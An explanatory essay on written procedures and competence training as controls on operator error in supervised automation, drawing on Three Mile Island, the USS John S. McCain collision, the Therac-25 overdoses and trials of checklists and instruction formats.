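# Written procedures and competence training as controls on operator error in supervised automation

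## Supervised automation, operator error and the two controls

A car with lane centering keeps itself in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. This is an everyday example of supervised automation, in which a system does the work and a person, the operator, monitors it and steps in when needed. In some models, the steering support stays on when the driver nudges the wheel, for instance to give a lorry more room, while in others the nudge switches it off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that most drivers believe their own car keeps steering after a nudge, whether or not it does. A driver who wrongly believes this can nudge the wheel, relax again and drift out of the lane.

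The dashboard shows whether lane centering is active, but most of the untrained people whom IIHS tested on one such display struggled to identify when the feature was inactive, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Some drivers do not even know that their car has lane keeping assistance. In *Do I have it?* (2026), Mohammad, Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,487 US drivers whose cars came with it as standard, according to a catalogue of factory equipment, and 29.4% said that their car lacked it. This figure measures whether drivers know what their car has, not whether they know what is switched on at a given moment. Researchers include both in mode awareness, and a driver who thinks that the car has no lane keeping is less able to interpret its icon.

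A written instruction might have helped these drivers, such as a card that explains the icon and what to do when it changes. Training might also have helped, if it ended with a check that the driver could read the display. Industries with far more dangerous equipment have relied on both for decades, and have had trouble with both. *Human factors* guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, states that badly managed procedures contributed to the Bhopal gas leak, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham Junction rail crash. HSE's *Training and competence* attributes the explosions at Esso's Longford gas plant and BP's Texas City refinery partly to badly managed competence. Manufacturers could also change the dashboard. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, leaned towards this option when he said that manufacturers should find a better way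 of alerting drivers who do not understand the display.

### What a supervisor of automation does

Engineers call the driver's job supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, uses the term for everything a person does when dealing with a complex, partly automatic process through a computer. The person is like a manager, who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

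They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning something for next time. Monitoring, by their definition, means watching the normal automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and now and then adjusting a set point, the target value that the automatic controller is meant to hold. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control to stop one task and start another, handle an emergency by hand, or make a repair. The supervisor makes small adjustments continually while monitoring, returns to giving new instructions some time after an intervention, and applies lessons to planning only at long intervals.

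Sheridan's *Automation* places a separate function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. A finer division is useful for studying error. The operator has to notice that a reading has changed, interpret what it means about the state of the system, decide what to do, and then do it. A driver who sees the lane icon vanish and thinks the car needs no help at the moment has noticed the change but misinterpreted it. A driver who interprets the icon correctly but waits for the system to come back by itself instead of steering has made a bad decision. Even a driver who understands the situation perfectly can press the wrong button.

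Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants, identified two tasks that automation leaves to operators. They monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly, and they take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not. If the system is good, operators rarely take over and mostly wait. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Her argument needs only that attention declines, and "cannot" may be too strong. This decline explains why plants rely on automatic alarms, but it is then unclear who will notice when an alarm has failed. The classic remedy is to make operators write down readings at intervals. Bainbridge was unimpressed by it, since people can copy numbers without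 taking them in.

Waiting also leaves the operator badly prepared to act. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no such time to prepare and has to act on minimal information. The automatic controller may also have compensated for a developing fault, so that no trend shows on the instruments until the fault is beyond control. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, call the resulting problems the "out-of-the-loop" phenomenon, in which operators lose track of what the system is doing, rely too heavily on a system that has been reliable, and become less vigilant.

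Some operators trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night operators switched to manual control unless managers were present. More generally, Sheridan and Hennessy say that operators act on how trustworthy they believe the system to be, whatever its actual reliability. For example, an operator who doubts the warning indicators spends the shift checking them.

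### Slips, mistakes and Rasmussen's three levels

"Operator error" is a poor diagnosis because it covers failures with different causes and remedies. The Energy Institute's *Human error and non compliance* (2011), a briefing note from a British professional body, points out that a remedy for one type of failure will not necessarily work for another.

Operator errors divide basically into slips and mistakes. In a slip, the operator intends the right action but carries it out wrongly. HSE gives the examples of pressing the wrong button and reading the wrong gauge, and groups slips with the closely related lapses, in which the operator forgets a step. In a mistake, the operator carries out the intended action, wrongly believing it to be right. Deliberate departures from a rule, which HSE calls violations, are a separate category, but HSE warns that people often see a violation where someone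 has really made a mistake because they were never properly trained in the procedure.

In 1983, Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, published an account of human performance that helps explain the source of each kind of error. He distinguished three levels of behaviour and illustrated them all with one control-panel instrument, a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve.

At the skill level, people act smoothly and without conscious attention, as when an operator holds the flow at its set point by correcting as the pointer drifts. At the rule level, the operator recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may have been learned from experience, a colleague or a written instruction. For example, the operator adjusts the flow if the valve is open and the flow is off its set point, but recalibrates the meter if the valve is closed and the meter still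 shows flow. The knowledge level applies when no stored rule resolves the problem. If the valve is closed and the meter still shows flow after recalibration, the operator has to reason from a mental model, a working idea of how the plant behaves and why, and may suspect a leak.

Rasmussen claims that an operator can use the same pointer position on a dial as a signal to track, as a sign that triggers a rule, or as a symbol to reason with. This distinction matters a great deal for status indicators, the lights, icons and readings that show what a system is doing. A sign can help the operator choose among known rules, but it can't help them work out an unfamiliar fault, and Rasmussen thought people found it hard to switch from reading an indicator as a sign to reading it as a symbol. He cited the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who testified after the 1979 accident that they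 had still been trying to determine which procedure to follow when nobody had written one for their situation.

Errors on the flowmeter panel can occur at each of these levels. An operator who means to close this valve but turns the one next to it has made a slip at the skill level. If liquid is leaking past the closed valve and the operator follows the usual rule and recalibrates a meter that was reading correctly, that is a mistake at the rule level. It is a serious one because the adjusted meter may now hide the leak. An operator who suspects a leak but misunderstands the pipework and searches in the wrong place has made a mistake at the knowledge level.

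Official advice does not pair each type of error with its own control, such as procedures for slips and training for mistakes. HSE holds that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, and recommends better design to make them less likely and less harmful. The Leadership and worker involvement toolkit's *Understanding human failure*, a sheet that a British construction industry forum wrote for small firms, gives the same advice about training but recommends procedures, particularly checklists, instead of design. For mistakes, HSE combines the two controls by prescribing "training based on good procedures". The construction forum prescribes procedures for predictable but non-routine high-risk tasks, where people may choose the wrong rule, and supervision with job aids and diagrams where inexperienced people would otherwise have to work out what to do. This advice is sensible, but neither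 source supports it with an experiment.

Rasmussen wrote that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour depends on the person's training and attention. Practice can therefore change the kind of error an operator is prone to, but does not eliminate error. A new operator who works a valve by consciously following a rule may choose the wrong rule. An experienced operator seldom will, but can turn the neighbouring valve when their attention wanders. HSE finds slips and lapses common in highly practised work, where people do not need to concentrate on what they are doing. It also cautions that some errors are hard to classify and may have several causes that need several remedies.

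### Procedures, competence, training and assessment

HSE defines procedures as "agreed safe ways of doing things". A written procedure records one of these ways. HSE counts checklists, decision aids, diagrams and flow-charts as well as numbered lists of steps, so a laminated card beside the flowmeter qualifies as much as a thick binder does. A note that one operator has taped to the panel for private use is not yet a procedure in this sense, even if its advice is excellent, because nobody else has agreed to it.

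HSE defines competence as a person's ability to take on their responsibilities and carry out their tasks to a recognised standard "on a regular basis". It combines skills, experience and knowledge. Training is one way to build competence, but HSE states that it is not sufficient on its own and that people need practice to consolidate what they have learned.

The phrase "on a regular basis" fits supervised automation poorly, because the operator's most important tasks may arise only once in several years. HSE addresses this by asking that competence systems take account of infrequent activities, emergencies and upsets, with refresher training for infrequent, complex or safety-critical tasks and, where appropriate, reassessment. Assessment here means testing a person's competence against a stated standard, so a certificate of attendance is not enough. Assessment also differs from validation,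 HSE's term for checking whether the training delivered what it was supposed to. A course can meet its aims on average even if a particular operator who took it still cannot read the panel.

A written procedure gives the operator an action to take when a problem occurs, while training changes what the operator knows beforehand. The card by the flowmeter might direct the operator to recalibrate once and, if the meter still shows flow, to treat the pipe as leaking. This turns a problem at Rasmussen's knowledge level into one at the rule level, even for someone who has never thought about leaks. But the operator must first notice the reading, recognise that the card applies and find it in time. Training can improve the noticing and interpreting as well as the action, and it can help in situations that no card describes, provided the operator retains the knowledge through years of not needing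 it. HSE calls procedures and competency "two sides of the same coin" and adds that procedures do not replace competency. One reason, given by Bainbridge, is that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator is expected to fill the gaps.

### What remains to settle

Advising an operator's employer to provide both good written procedures and good training does not explain whether an error came from a missing instruction or from a misunderstanding of what the indicators meant. An investigator can nearly always find some of each after the event, and the choice of remedy depends on which one caused the error. Employers also need to know which control works better for which kinds of error, because money and training hours are limited and they have to decide how to use the next hour.

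Findings from control rooms, ships, cockpits and cars may or may not hold for people who oversee AI systems, but researchers already use the same vocabulary to describe that work. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced software developers supervise AI coding agents, programs that plan and carry out programming tasks with little direction, and had the developers draw diagrams of how they worked. The researchers used these diagrams to rework Sheridan's five steps into seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Bainbridge saw waiting, the third of these stages, as a hazard of the job.

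The likeness to older supervisory work is suggestive, but some of it may come from the method. Park and colleagues introduced Sheridan's framework to the developers before anyone drew a diagram, though they stressed that the developers need not follow it. Their study also describes how supervision is organised but does not measure how often it fails. The researchers note that Sheridan's framework grew up around machines that executed goals or instructions people had specified, whereas a coding agent has much more freedom to choose how it does the task. This difference could matter more than the likeness. A flowmeter has a set point, and a closed valve should pass no flow, but an overseer reviewing code that an agent wrote to meet a loosely worded request often has no such reference value. This makes it harder to specify when the overseer should follow a procedure, and harder to set a standard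 for assessing the overseer.

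## Whether misread indicators or missing instructions cause the error

To find out whether an operator lacked an instruction or misunderstood an indicator, an investigator has to start with the equipment. Suppose a valve should be closed. A sensor may detect whether it is actually open or shut, and wiring or software turns the sensor's output into a signal on a panel. The operator interprets the signal, for example as "the valve is shut", and acts on that interpretation. The action changes the equipment, and the sequence starts again.

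Failures can occur at any step between the system's state and the operator's action. There may be no sensor, or the state may lie outside the sensor's range. A correct reading can reach the panel late, be hard to notice among many alarms, or appear where nobody is looking. Even when the operator sees the signal, they can still misinterpret it, decide wrongly or slip, like the driver with the lane icon.

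A command indication shows the command sent to a piece of equipment, with no sensor to confirm what the equipment did. For example, a light may come on when the control circuit sends a "close" signal to a valve, whether or not the valve closes. The light is almost always right, because valves almost always close when signaled. An operator who has never seen the light be wrong has had little chance to learn that it can be.

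Neither a written procedure nor training can replace a missing sensor. At best, they get the operator to check a doubtful signal against another, which requires the operator to know that the signal is doubtful.

### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a relief valve on top of its pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. On 28 March 1979 the pressure rose and the valve opened, as it should have. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The valve's control room light was a command indication, which showed only that the "close" signal had been sent. The operators believed that the valve had closed and did not heed other indications that it was still open.

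The plant had this light because the valve had stuck open a year earlier. Whoever specified the light had good reason to know that the valve could fail to close, but the light could not show operators when that happened.

Another clue was the temperature of the tailpipe, which carries away whatever comes through the relief valve. A written procedure required operators to close the block valve, a second valve on the same line, when the temperature exceeded 130°F. The President's Commission found that the tailpipe had been well above 130°F for weeks and that the block valve was still open. Operators had also never received adequate information about how hot the pipe should get after the relief valve opened, so a hot tailpipe on the day of the accident was weak evidence of a new problem. If operators had followed the procedure in the preceding weeks, the relief valve could have stuck open without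 causing a leak.

The emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve omitted the vital warning that the plant would have a loss-of-coolant accident unless somebody closed the block valve.

The most damaging action, however, followed from a different reading, the water level in the pressuriser. An emergency system that pumps water into the reactor at high pressure had started automatically. The operators cut its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because the level was high and they feared that the pressuriser was filling up completely. They were used to keeping the level at a specified value. But with the valve on top of the pressuriser open, the level rose while the reactor was losing water, so a high level no longer meant that the system was full. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged.

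The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency water on. The misleading light, which is often the focus when people retell the accident, helps to explain why the leak went on for so long.

The President's Commission thought that the operators' training may have been adequate for normal running, but that even senior operators lacked the depth of understanding to deal with so confusing an accident. The panel showed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, for instance, but did not directly indicate that the two together meant the water was turning to steam. Operators had to work that out while more than 100 alarms went off, and they had never been specifically trained in the dangers of steam forming. The commission also found that the procedures were at the least very confusing, and could be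 read in a way that would lead operators to do exactly what they did.

Eighteen months earlier, much the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency water, apparently because of the rising level. There was no serious harm because the plant was running at only 9 per cent power and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An internal Babcock & Wilcox memorandum described uncovering of the core as "quite possible, perhaps probable" if the same thing happened at full power. A senior engineer at the company urged that operators get clear instructions 13 months before Three Mile Island, but no new instructions followed.

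An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had spotted the danger too. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer the engineer and never passed the concern on to its customers. Its training programme also did not highlight the nine earlier times relief valves had stuck open at its plants. Operators could have learned about the problem from a procedure or in a classroom, but the company did not use either to inform them.

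### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the busy Singapore Strait. The helmsman was both steering and working the throttles, and was struggling to hold the course, so the commanding officer ordered the sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the throttles. According to the timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017), the lee helm also took control of the steering, at 05:20:39, without the bridge team knowing. The transfer centred the rudder, which the helmsman had been holding one to four degrees to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to turn left. At 05:21 the helmsman reported that he had lost steering.

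The steering was working, and the console showed which station had control of it, but the crew did not take this in. ProPublica journalists rebuilt the console as a 3D model from manuals and photographs, and concluded in *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* that this setting was easy to miss. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the light could not have shown the operators the valve's true position. Nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had really failed, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau.

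The crew also misunderstood the throttles. The ship has two propeller shafts, and sailors normally gang, or link, the throttles so that moving one moves both. The lee helmsman did not realise that transferring the throttles to another station unlinks them. When the commanding officer ordered a lower speed, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right one kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship harder into its left turn. Steering then passed to a third station, at the stern, with the rudder set 33 degrees to the left. The ships collided just before 05:24, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died.

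The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) faulted the written procedures, the training and the equipment. Its 27 findings, which PassageMaker, a boating magazine, reprinted, include these:

- The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations.
- Training did not ensure that the crew could perform basic functions such as that transfer.
- The design of the touch screens made the errors more likely.

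The Navy has since announced that it will replace the touch screens with mechanical controls, as Professional Mariner reported.

*HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's commentary on the official reports, gives more detail on the first two findings. The technical manual did not explain what the "ganged" indicator on the screen meant. The lee helmsman had qualified for his post eight weeks before the collision and was on loan from another ship, the Antietam, which had a different bridge system. The assessment that sailors on the McCain passed to qualify did not test whether they could transfer control from one station to another, which was the task that went wrong. The Navy found that even the most senior officer responsible for these training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer the steering.

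Some of the written instructions were sound, and the crew did not follow them. The system's written guidance said to normally use a computer-assisted mode, in which two people at different stations had to act before steering control could pass between them. The commanding officer had instead ordered backup manual mode, in which any station could take the steering without another station's agreement. He told investigators that he thought it gave a more direct connection, and captains of similar ships had told him they preferred it too.

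The ship also had an emergency procedure for loss of steering, which began with pressing an override button. The NTSB concluded that pressing it would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. The helmsman did not press it because he thought it would transfer steering control to the stern. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety and navigation, skipped the step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. According to the Navy's timeline, the steering had left that mode only about 20 seconds before the helmsman's report.

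### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses. They had the most information about two accidents in Tyler, Texas.

In March 1986, the Tyler operator typed the code for X-rays when she meant electrons, and quickly corrected it. A software fault, which appeared only when someone edited the prescription as fast as a practised operator does, left the machine wrongly set up. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready". She started the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. She pressed P for "proceed", the normal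 response to a pause, and the machine stopped again with the same message. The patient died five months later. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the possible dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180.

A sheet on the side of the machine listed Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error but did not explain the term. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, quotes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) memorandum confirming that the operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes. The maintenance manual listed the numbers without explaining them.

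The FDA also complained that the program gave no warning when the radiation was too strong for the sensors to measure. This very probably explains why the screen showed a huge overdose as an underdose.

Operators had little reason to suspect any of this. One who was involved in an overdose testified that her training had led her to think it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient. She was also used to malfunction messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

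### A test for telling the causes apart

Investigators of the McCain collision had much the same facts but named different causes. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Singapore's conclusions mention training and familiarisation but not the written procedures. In a public statement, the US Navy blamed the collision primarily on complacency, over-confidence and "lack of procedural compliance", with poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor. It also said that nobody on the bridge had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency. People are unlikely to comply reliably with a procedure for a console they do not know how to work.

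A better way to separate the causes is to take one action at a time and imagine the operator in two different situations. In the first, the operator has the same beliefs as before but also has a correct instruction to hand. In the second, the instructions are unchanged, but the operator correctly understands what the indicators mean.

| With a correct instruction and the same beliefs | With correct understanding and the same instructions | What the error came from |
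|---|---|---|
| The operator acts correctly | The operator still errs | A missing or faulty instruction |
| The operator still errs | The operator acts correctly | A misunderstanding |
| The operator acts correctly | The operator acts correctly | Both, and either remedy would have been enough |
| The operator still errs | The operator still errs | Both, and neither remedy is enough alone, or something else, such as the design |

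The failure to close the block valve at Three Mile Island looks like a misunderstanding. Adding the missing sentence to the stuck-valve procedure would probably have changed nothing, because operators who believe a valve is shut do not look up what to do when it is stuck open. Operators who knew that the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position, would have had a reason to doubt it and look for other evidence. The Davis-Besse crew closed their block valve within about 20 minutes without any of the new instructions that the engineer later asked for.

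Either a more precise instruction or a better understanding of the pressuriser level would probably have stopped the operators from cutting the emergency water. A rule such as "leave the water on while the pressure is falling, whatever the pressuriser level" would have applied even if the operators did not know there was a leak. The commission thought that the accident could have been prevented if Babcock & Wilcox had heeded its engineer's call for more precise instructions. Operators who understood why the level was rising would have left the water on without such a rule. I have less confidence in the rule, because operators at this plant had already tolerated a tailpipe temperature above their written limit for weeks.

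The test can separate at least three errors by the McCain's crew. The unintended transfer of steering probably had both causes. The sailors were trying to transfer throttle control and had neither written steps nor enough practice to do it without them. Either steps or practice might have prevented the error, although an unplanned order in heavy traffic left little time to read. A written warning that a transfer unlinks the throttles would also have helped prevent the throttle mismatch, as would knowing what the "ganged" indicator meant.

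The skipped override button step is the clearest result in the three cases because the correct instruction already existed. Two people skipped the step because they misunderstood the button and the steering mode, and they would otherwise have had no reason to do so. An investigator who records only that the crew failed to follow the procedure misses this, and could make the mistake HSE warns about of treating such an error as a violation.

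ProPublica's journalists wondered whether any amount of training could have been adequate for such a console. If not, even the misunderstanding was a design problem. But they formed this impression from a model, and nobody tested it on trained sailors. The NTSB evidently thought training could help. The recommendations summarised in its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) include written steps for every transfer, demonstrated proficiency in making transfers, and recognised design principles for future upgrades.

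For the Therac-25, the question is what would have stopped the operator from pressing P to proceed after Malfunction 54. An instruction to check on the patient and call the hospital's physicist after any Malfunction 54 would probably have stopped her, whatever she believed about the dose. Knowing that the code meant "too high or too low" might not have. The display showed 6 units out of 202, so she would have had reason to think the dose was too low and to proceed, unless she also knew that the display could be wrong.

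Three weeks later, the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again, with a different patient. This time she rushed into the treatment room, though Leveson and Turner mention no new instructions in the meantime. Her earlier experience may have changed her response, but the intercom may have too. It had been broken in March, but now it worked, and she heard a loud noise from the machine and the patient moaning. The machine had delivered the overdose before it displayed any message, and the patient died. Neither instructions about the message nor understanding it could have prevented that first dose. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but separate hardware circuits kept its beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses.

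### Where the test gives no single answer

Whether a correct instruction would have helped can depend on which instruction the investigator imagines. "If the relief valve is stuck open, close the block valve" is useless to an operator who thinks the valve is shut. But an operator can follow "If the tailpipe is above a certain temperature, close the block valve" by reading the temperature, without diagnosing the fault. The nuclear industry later built its symptom-based emergency procedures on this idea. So an investigator who finds that a correct instruction would not have helped may only have considered the wrong kind of instruction.

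Some written material also serves as both procedure and training. The lack of a manual entry explaining Malfunction 54 looks like a fault in the procedures, but such an entry would work by changing what the operator understands. The same is true of the missing explanation of the "ganged" indicator. In such cases, asking what the operator needed to know, and when, is more useful than arguing about which department should have supplied it.

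Official coding schemes allow for several causes at once. The US Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (DOE-STD-1197-2024) provides a tree of cause codes for incidents at the department's facilities. Its human performance branch sorts errors by Rasmussen's skill, rule and knowledge levels, with a further group for work practices. In five other branches, the 2024 revision added text prompting analysts to connect these errors with causes in the management system. This is sensible because the type of error does not identify the remedy. Skipping the override button was arguably a rule-based error, but analysts cannot tell from that label whether the rule was missing, badly written or misunderstood.

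The same revision removed the standard's examples of corrective actions. The drafters reasoned that an analyst who struggles to think of a correction has probably not found a specific enough cause. That may be true, but even a specific cause can justify several different corrections. If operators mistook a command indication for the valve's actual position, for example, that would justify a new procedure, a training session or a different indicator light.

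### The objection from hindsight

The people who apply the test must judge what would have happened, and they already know how the accident ended. They know which of the 100 alarms mattered, and they can always write an instruction that would have prevented the accident. At Tyler, a rule against editing the prescription quickly would have prevented both overdoses, even if the operator didn't understand the reason for it. But nobody there knew that speed mattered until after the second overdose, when the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault. It would be unfair to everyone at the hospital to judge the March treatment by the absence of that rule.

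One safeguard is to count an instruction as missing only if somebody could have written it before the accident. Three Mile Island clearly meets this condition, since an engineer had asked for the instruction 13 months earlier. The McCain collision also meets it, because the missing steps for transferring control describe how the console normally works. The Therac-25 case is less clear. AECL's quality control manager testified that the company had found a cursor key problem at two clinics in 1985 and thought it had fixed it, but Leveson and Turner could not determine whether this problem was related to the Tyler accidents.

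Another safeguard is to check what other operators did in the same situation. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island both cut back the emergency water when the pressuriser level rose. This suggests a shared cause, such as training, instructions or the behaviour of the reactor, and makes individual carelessness a less likely explanation.

Singapore's investigators ran what they called a substitution test, putting another person in the role of the tanker's master in a ship simulator to see whether he or she would respond differently to the same events. Like the real master, the stand-in slowed down instead of turning, but ordered the engines full astern, where the master had ordered half ahead. One stand-in is very little evidence, and the test concerned the tanker, not the destroyer. It also could not have separated the effects of missing instructions and missing training, because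 the stand-in received neither a better instruction nor better training. To separate them, investigators would need to test several stand-ins, giving some the missing instruction and others the missing training.

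## How written procedures prevent error and where they fail

Operators can forget a step in a task they have done hundreds of times, and they are more likely to forget one in a task they last did three years ago. A written procedure lets them read the steps instead of recalling them. It also fixes the order, which matters when one step makes the next one safe, and it can prompt checks that people tend to leave out because the result is nearly always the same. If operators tick off each step, they can resume at the right line after answering a call.

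Operators get these benefits even if they do not know why each step is there. HSE's *Revitalising procedures* still advises writers to give the reason for a critical step, and an operator who knows the reason is more likely to notice when the step no longer fits. HSE says the choice between full step-by-step instructions and a shorter job aid, such as a checklist, should depend on how serious an error would be, the task's complexity and frequency, and the competence of the people doing it.

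### An alarm response procedure, line by line

An alarm response procedure states what one alarm means and what to do about it. Its writer has to decide which errors to address. *Intelligent Operating Procedures* (Embrey and Marshall, 2016) describes a method for deciding this for operating procedures in general. Experienced operators first agree on how they really do the task. For each step, the group then considers what could go wrong and what would follow, using prompts such as "action omitted" or "wrong object checked". Serious consequences become warnings, printed at the step they concern. In one petrochemical example, the step for putting a pressure controller into automatic carries a warning that a controller left in manual will not respond to rising pressure in the vessel.

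The procedure below applies the same idea to an alarm at an invented plant, where a pump fills a tank. The automatic system should close the inlet valve when the tank is 85 per cent full, and the alarm sounds at 90 per cent.

| Line of the procedure | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Tank 4 level high. The tank is 90% full. Filling should have stopped at 85%. | Taking the alarm for a routine message that filling has finished |
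| At full flow, the tank overflows 20 minutes after this alarm. | Leaving the alarm until after less urgent ones |
| Tick each step when you finish it. | Skipping or repeating a step after an interruption |
| 1. Press STOP on Pump 4. | Looking for the cause while the tank fills, or stopping the wrong pump |
| Warning: the "inlet closed" light shows only that the system sent a close signal. The valve may still be open. | Trusting a command indication |
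| 2. Check that flow meter F4 reads 0. | Assuming that the flow stopped because someone pressed the button |
| 3. If F4 reads above 0, tell the outside operator to close hand valve V4. | Waiting for the automatic valve, or choosing the wrong hand valve |
| 4. Watch level gauge L4 for 5 minutes. | Treating the problem as over once the alarm is silent |
| 5. If L4 is still rising, sound the site alarm. | Hesitating over whether the situation is bad enough to call for help |
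| 6. Leave Pump 4 off until the shift supervisor signs here. | Restarting the pump before anyone has found the fault |

The layout follows HSE's rules. Each numbered step has one action and starts with a verb where possible, and the quantities match those on the displays. The warning explains a consequence instead of giving an order. It comes before step 2 because an operator might glance at the light and skip the meter at that step.

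The operator can follow step 1 without knowing why the level is high. The inlet valve may have stuck, the automatic control may have failed, or the level gauge may be reading too high. Stopping the pump is right in the first two cases and causes only a delay in the third. But if the gauge sticks at 60 per cent and the alarm depends on that gauge, the alarm never sounds and nobody opens the procedure.

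### From event-based to symptom-based procedures

Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear plants relied on event-based emergency procedures. Each covered one kind of accident, such as a broken cooling pipe or a ruptured steam generator tube, and the crew had to work out which accident had occurred before they could choose the right procedure. A crew that got the diagnosis wrong could carry out every step correctly and still be using the wrong procedure. If two faults occurred at once, there might be no procedure that covered both.

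The industry then moved to symptom-based procedures, in which operators act on instrument readings. They check, for instance, whether the cooling water is safely below its boiling point and whether the steam generators hold enough water to carry heat away. If a reading is outside its limit, they take the action that brings it back. The same action often suits several causes. A reactor that is losing water needs more water, whether the leak is in a pipe or a valve.

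Operators have less to diagnose when a procedure asks them to compare a reading with a limit, which is much easier than choosing between explanations for a dozen readings. A crew can keep the reactor core covered even if it is wrong about the cause of the problem or has no idea what it is.

The crew still has to do some diagnosis. Plants kept procedures for particular accidents, but the crew now reaches them through steps in a general procedure, whose writers have done part of the reasoning in advance. Adding water does not stop a leak, so someone eventually has to find it.

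Risk analysts have estimated how much procedures affect error. *Human Factors: Procedures and Instructions* (2014), published by Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, quotes some figures from SPAR-H, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method. SPAR-H estimates human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion. It starts from 1 per cent for a diagnosis task. Analysts multiply this by 50 if there is no procedure, by 20 if the procedure is incomplete, and by 0.5 if it is symptom-oriented. On these figures, lacking a procedure raises the probability of error far more than making an existing one symptom-oriented lowers it. The multipliers are meant for risk calculations and are not error rates observed in a control room.

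### Trials of written aids

In a trial published in 2013, Alexander Arriaga of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues directly measured what a written aid adds for operating-room teams that are already trained. They randomly assigned 17 teams from three Boston-area hospitals to manage half of 106 simulated crises with a set of checklists and the other half from memory, HealthDay reported. The crises included severe allergic reactions, air bubbles in the bloodstream, and heavy bleeding followed by a dangerous heart rhythm, according to NEJM Clinician.

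The teams missed 23 per cent of the lifesaving steps when they worked from memory and 6 per cent when they had the checklists, and every team did better with the checklists. After the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the scenario, learning and fatigue, teams with a checklist were 0.28 times as likely to miss a step as teams without one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42).

These were working clinical teams, so a general lack of training is an unlikely explanation for the missed steps. The trial is good evidence that competent people omit steps under pressure and that having a checklist on hand prevents many of these omissions. However, the researchers measured how many steps the teams performed and did not measure whether this saved patients. They also supplied the checklists, so the trial did not test whether a team in a real crisis would recognise the crisis and think to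 fetch the right checklist.

Hammann, Hurst and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of algorithmic, textual and pictorial forms of representation*, compared flowcharts, text and pictures as formats for the same instructions, on a task much closer to supervised automation. They asked 93 people, 79 of whom had no experience with simulators, to land a simulated airliner using the autopilot. This took 14 steps in a fixed order, such as setting the flaps, entering a heading and lowering the landing gear. Each participant received one format, with 31 people in each group.

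| | Pictures | Text | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 26 of 31 | 13 of 31 | 13 of 31 |
| Landed at all, on or off the runway | 29 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 18 of 31 |
| Error probability, kind of step done for the first time | 9% | 21% | 23% |
| Error probability, kind of step done before | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Pictures doubled the number of runway landings, but their advantage came from steps that were new to the participant. On repeated steps, the differences were small and not statistically significant. Hammann and colleagues suggest this is because only the pictures showed where the controls were. If so, pictures mainly helped beginners find the controls, and an operator who knows the panel would gain much less from them. The flowchart did no better than plain text, perhaps because a task with a fixed order has few branches to show.

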